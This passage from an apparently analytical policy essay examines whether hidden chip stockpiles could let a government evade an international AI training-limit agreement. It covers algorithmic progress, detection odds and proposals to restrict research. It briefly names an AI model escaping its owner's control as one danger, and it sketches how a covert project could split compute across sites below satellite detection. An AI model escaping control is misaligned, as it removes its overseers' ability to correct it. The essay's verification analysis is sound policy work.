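The loosest of the published proposals bans training above 10^27 FLOP, and the hidden chips would reach that in 77 days. They would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than two hours. A run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of xAI's Grok 4 run, would take 39 days.

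That assumes the chips work as a single cluster, which would be very hard to hide. At the H100's efficiency, 500,000 of them would draw about 500 megawatts. Satellites can reliably detect a 10-megawatt site, so a government would need at least 50 sites to keep each one below that level. At the rate of loss Epoch AI reports for decentralised training, 50 sites would waste about half their compute, but they could still do the equivalent of about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, more than twice the loosest limit.

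Whether the hidden stock's share or its total matters more depends on the danger. If the fear is that one country will gain a military advantage over another, the share matters most, and 1/200 is very little. Epoch AI argues that a US government project pooling private companies' chips could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. The hidden stock would need more than 40 years to complete the same run.

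If the fear is that a model will help someone make a biological weapon or escape its owner's control, the total matters more. Stronger models elsewhere might help defend against such a model, but they would not make it harmless. A project with 0.25 percent of the world's chips could still cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent.

The share also matters less if everyone else has stopped. One of the scenario's authors argues that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because monitored AI would keep improving. Under a long shutdown, the same project might improve its methods tenfold or a hundredfold while governments argued about how to restart, and come close to automating AI research. A stricter agreement can therefore make evasion more valuable, even if it also makes evasion harder.

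### How falling compute needs close the gap

Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability, because they find better training methods and better data. This is called algorithmic progress. Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the time a project takes to make up for having G times less compute is

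years = log G ÷ log r

If G is 200 and training needs fall threefold a year, the hidden chips could, after 4.8 years, train whatever the entire monitored research stock could have trained at the start. If needs fall sixtyfold a year, this would take 1.3 years.

The covert developers would not have caught up, because monitored developers would also have the better methods, and probably more chips. If monitored compute doubled every year, a fixed hidden stock would fall from 1/200 of it to 1/6,400 in five years. Over the same period, the models that the covert project could train would become far more capable. The project would therefore get closer to a particular dangerous ability even as the balance of power shifted further against it.

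The formula assumes that the evader learns of every improvement at once and that its chips never fail. The table drops the second assumption and reduces the chip stock by 16 percent a year, as would happen if chips failed at Meta's rate and were not repaired. The bottom row uses the 50 percent yearly gain that Rahman assumes under a strict agreement.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to close a 200-fold gap | Years if chips fail and nobody replaces them |
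|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 3-fold | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 1.5-fold | 13 | 23 |

Wear makes little difference if methods improve quickly, but it adds a decade if they improve slowly. The 13 years in the bottom row are consistent with the scenario's "north of a decade", although the two calculations measure different things.

An agreement could slow algorithmic progress by leaving researchers with fewer chips for experiments. Under Plan A, companies would also have less to gain from a discovery because they would have to publish it. Plan A calls for governments to steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks or software designed together with a particular chip.

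How much this would help depends on how many discoveries need large amounts of compute. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant said that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute, but gave no source. Barnett found that half of past pretraining innovations needed no more than eight H100s, which suggests that compute matters less. Both claims could be true if the innovations that needed more compute produced most of the progress.

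Nobody knows how far compute needs could fall, either. One reader of the scenario cited an estimate that a human brain does about 10^15 FLOP per second, the same as a single H100. That estimate is very uncertain, and nobody knows how to write a program that would get human-level ability from an H100. But if it is even roughly right, half a million chips are already enough for very capable AI, and an evader who has them is missing only the method.

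### Whether to limit research as well

For this reason, some people want an agreement to cover research as well as chips. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would restrict dangerous AI research along with the scale of training. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it relies on openness, and its rules apply mostly to large clusters.

A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion argued that this is not enough, because researchers will probably discover and publish a learning method efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. He proposed limiting advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearance, and having Chinese officials and researchers work permanently in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. The United States has long restricted what experts may publish about nuclear weapons and military radar.

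One of the scenario's authors replied that he was open to stronger restrictions if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm. His main worry was that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and developers' safety claims. Published research also helps outsiders notice dangerous practices.

Another participant made the more basic objection that if officials from both countries worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an extremely efficient method as soon as anyone discovered it. Each could then secretly run it on hidden chips. The critic accepted that this would still be very bad news, and said that secrecy was meant to delay the discovery. Restrictions on publication would therefore be most effective against companies and small groups, and least effective against the two governments, which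 are best able to hide a large stock of chips.

A third proposal is to let research continue but restrict the supply of chips much more heavily than Plan A does. A participant who had worked on the scenario guessed that in many cases this would buy 15 to 30 years. It would also avoid a weakness of Plan A, which lets monitored compute keep growing. That growth shrinks the covert project's share of compute, but if the agreement collapsed, developers could use all the additional chips to race. Plan A's remedy is to make new data centres easy to destroy, for example by building them in third countries, or to give the rival government a way to disable them. Governments would probably find that harder to accept than inspections.

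### The chance of being caught

A project that needs years to succeed must also stay hidden for years. If its chance of discovery is q each year, whatever happened in earlier years, its chance of discovery within n years is

1 − (1 − q)^n

At 20 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of discovery reaches 67 percent after five years. An evader who needed 1.3 years to close the 200-fold gap would face a 25 percent chance of discovery. That chance would rise to 66 percent if closing the gap took 4.8 years, and to 95 percent if it took 13. Slower algorithmic progress therefore gives inspectors more years to find the project.

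The weak point is the assumption that inspectors have an independent chance of finding a project each year. Whether they find it depends largely on things that stay the same, such as how well its builders chose the sites and how loyal the staff are. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless, with a 38 percent chance of discovery each year, and half are careful, with a 2 percent chance. The average chance in the first year is 20 percent. But inspectors would have found only 50 percent of the projects after five years and 59 percent after ten, compared with 67 and 89 percent if every project had a 20 percent chance of discovery each year.

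Most surviving projects would be careful ones. In this example, about nine in ten of those still hidden after five years are careful, and any given hidden project has only about a 5 percent chance of being found in the sixth year. Years without a discovery are therefore weaker evidence about the future than the simple formula suggests, for an evader deciding whether to continue and for a government deciding whether to trust the agreement.

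Inspections can fail the same way year after year, as they did with Iraq's calutrons. Further visits to the declared sites did little to raise the chance of finding the undeclared ones. To make each year's result depend less on the last, inspectors would have to change their methods and the places they visit.

The yearly chance of detection could also rise. Staff leave and may talk, broken equipment needs replacing, and inspectors can go back to old sales records and satellite pictures with better tools, much as anti-doping laboratories retest stored samples. If the chance started at 20 percent and rose by 5 points a year, the total chance over five years would be 84 percent. *AI 2040* relies on an improvement of this kind, since it expresses more confidence in detection in 2040 than in the early years. It describes detection of a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents as very likely even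 without the new technology, but with less certainty.

Discovery also has to lead to action. The supplement's estimate covers chips China could acquire without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, and a government may have strong suspicions long before it has proof. If Gsponer and Hurni are right that Iraq's interest in calutrons was known from 1979, the delay between the first warning and the end of the programme was longer than most of the times calculated above. An evader who needs only another year can delay action for that long with denials and negotiations over access.

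### The facts on which the positions differ

The AI Futures Project thinks hidden projects would be too slow to matter for about a decade, as long as governments agree early enough and carry out the plan competently. MIRI's researchers think a project spread across many sites would be too exposed. Their argument depends more on people and chips than on compute, but a faster fall in compute needs would still weaken it, because a smaller project needs fewer of both.

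Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips is the part of verification likely to fail first. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's view, because an agreement can still hold if the search misses 1 percent of the world's chips, provided that 1 percent is too little to be dangerous for the next ten years.

Alexander argues that this period will end once developers can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's hardware. Agreements between governments that do not trust each other would then be impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He expects this within a few decades and considers the collapse of the agreement a bigger risk in the meantime. He points to the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years, and to New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026. The critic who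 wants secrecy thinks a training method that efficient could come at any time, and that limits on compute would then fail with little warning.

Most of the disagreement is about how quickly compute needs would fall under an agreement. If they fell 1.5-fold a year, a compute stock the size of the scenario's would stay far from the starting frontier for more than a decade, while at 60-fold a year it would reach that frontier before inspectors had finished registering small clusters. Governments could measure the rate before signing an agreement by asking researchers each year to reproduce a fixed result with as little compute as possible. Because this would measure research without an agreement, the result would be an upper limit on the rate under an agreement that worked as intended.

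The size of the first hidden stock matters less than it seems to in the argument, at least over the range in the paper. If China had 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as in the scenario, the time to close the gap at a threefold yearly fall would drop from 4.8 years to 3.8, because tripling the stock has the same effect as one year of threefold progress. At a 1.5-fold yearly fall, it would drop from 13 years to about 10.

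The starting date could make a larger difference. The scenario's agreement begins about a year before AI can take over the coding work in AI research, and one of its authors says that covert projects become much more worrying if governments wait until after that point. The evader would then start with a model that could do much of the research itself, and could run thousands of copies of it at once on hidden chips. Most of this work does not need fast links between sites, so spreading the chips across sites would hinder it much less than it hinders a large training run.
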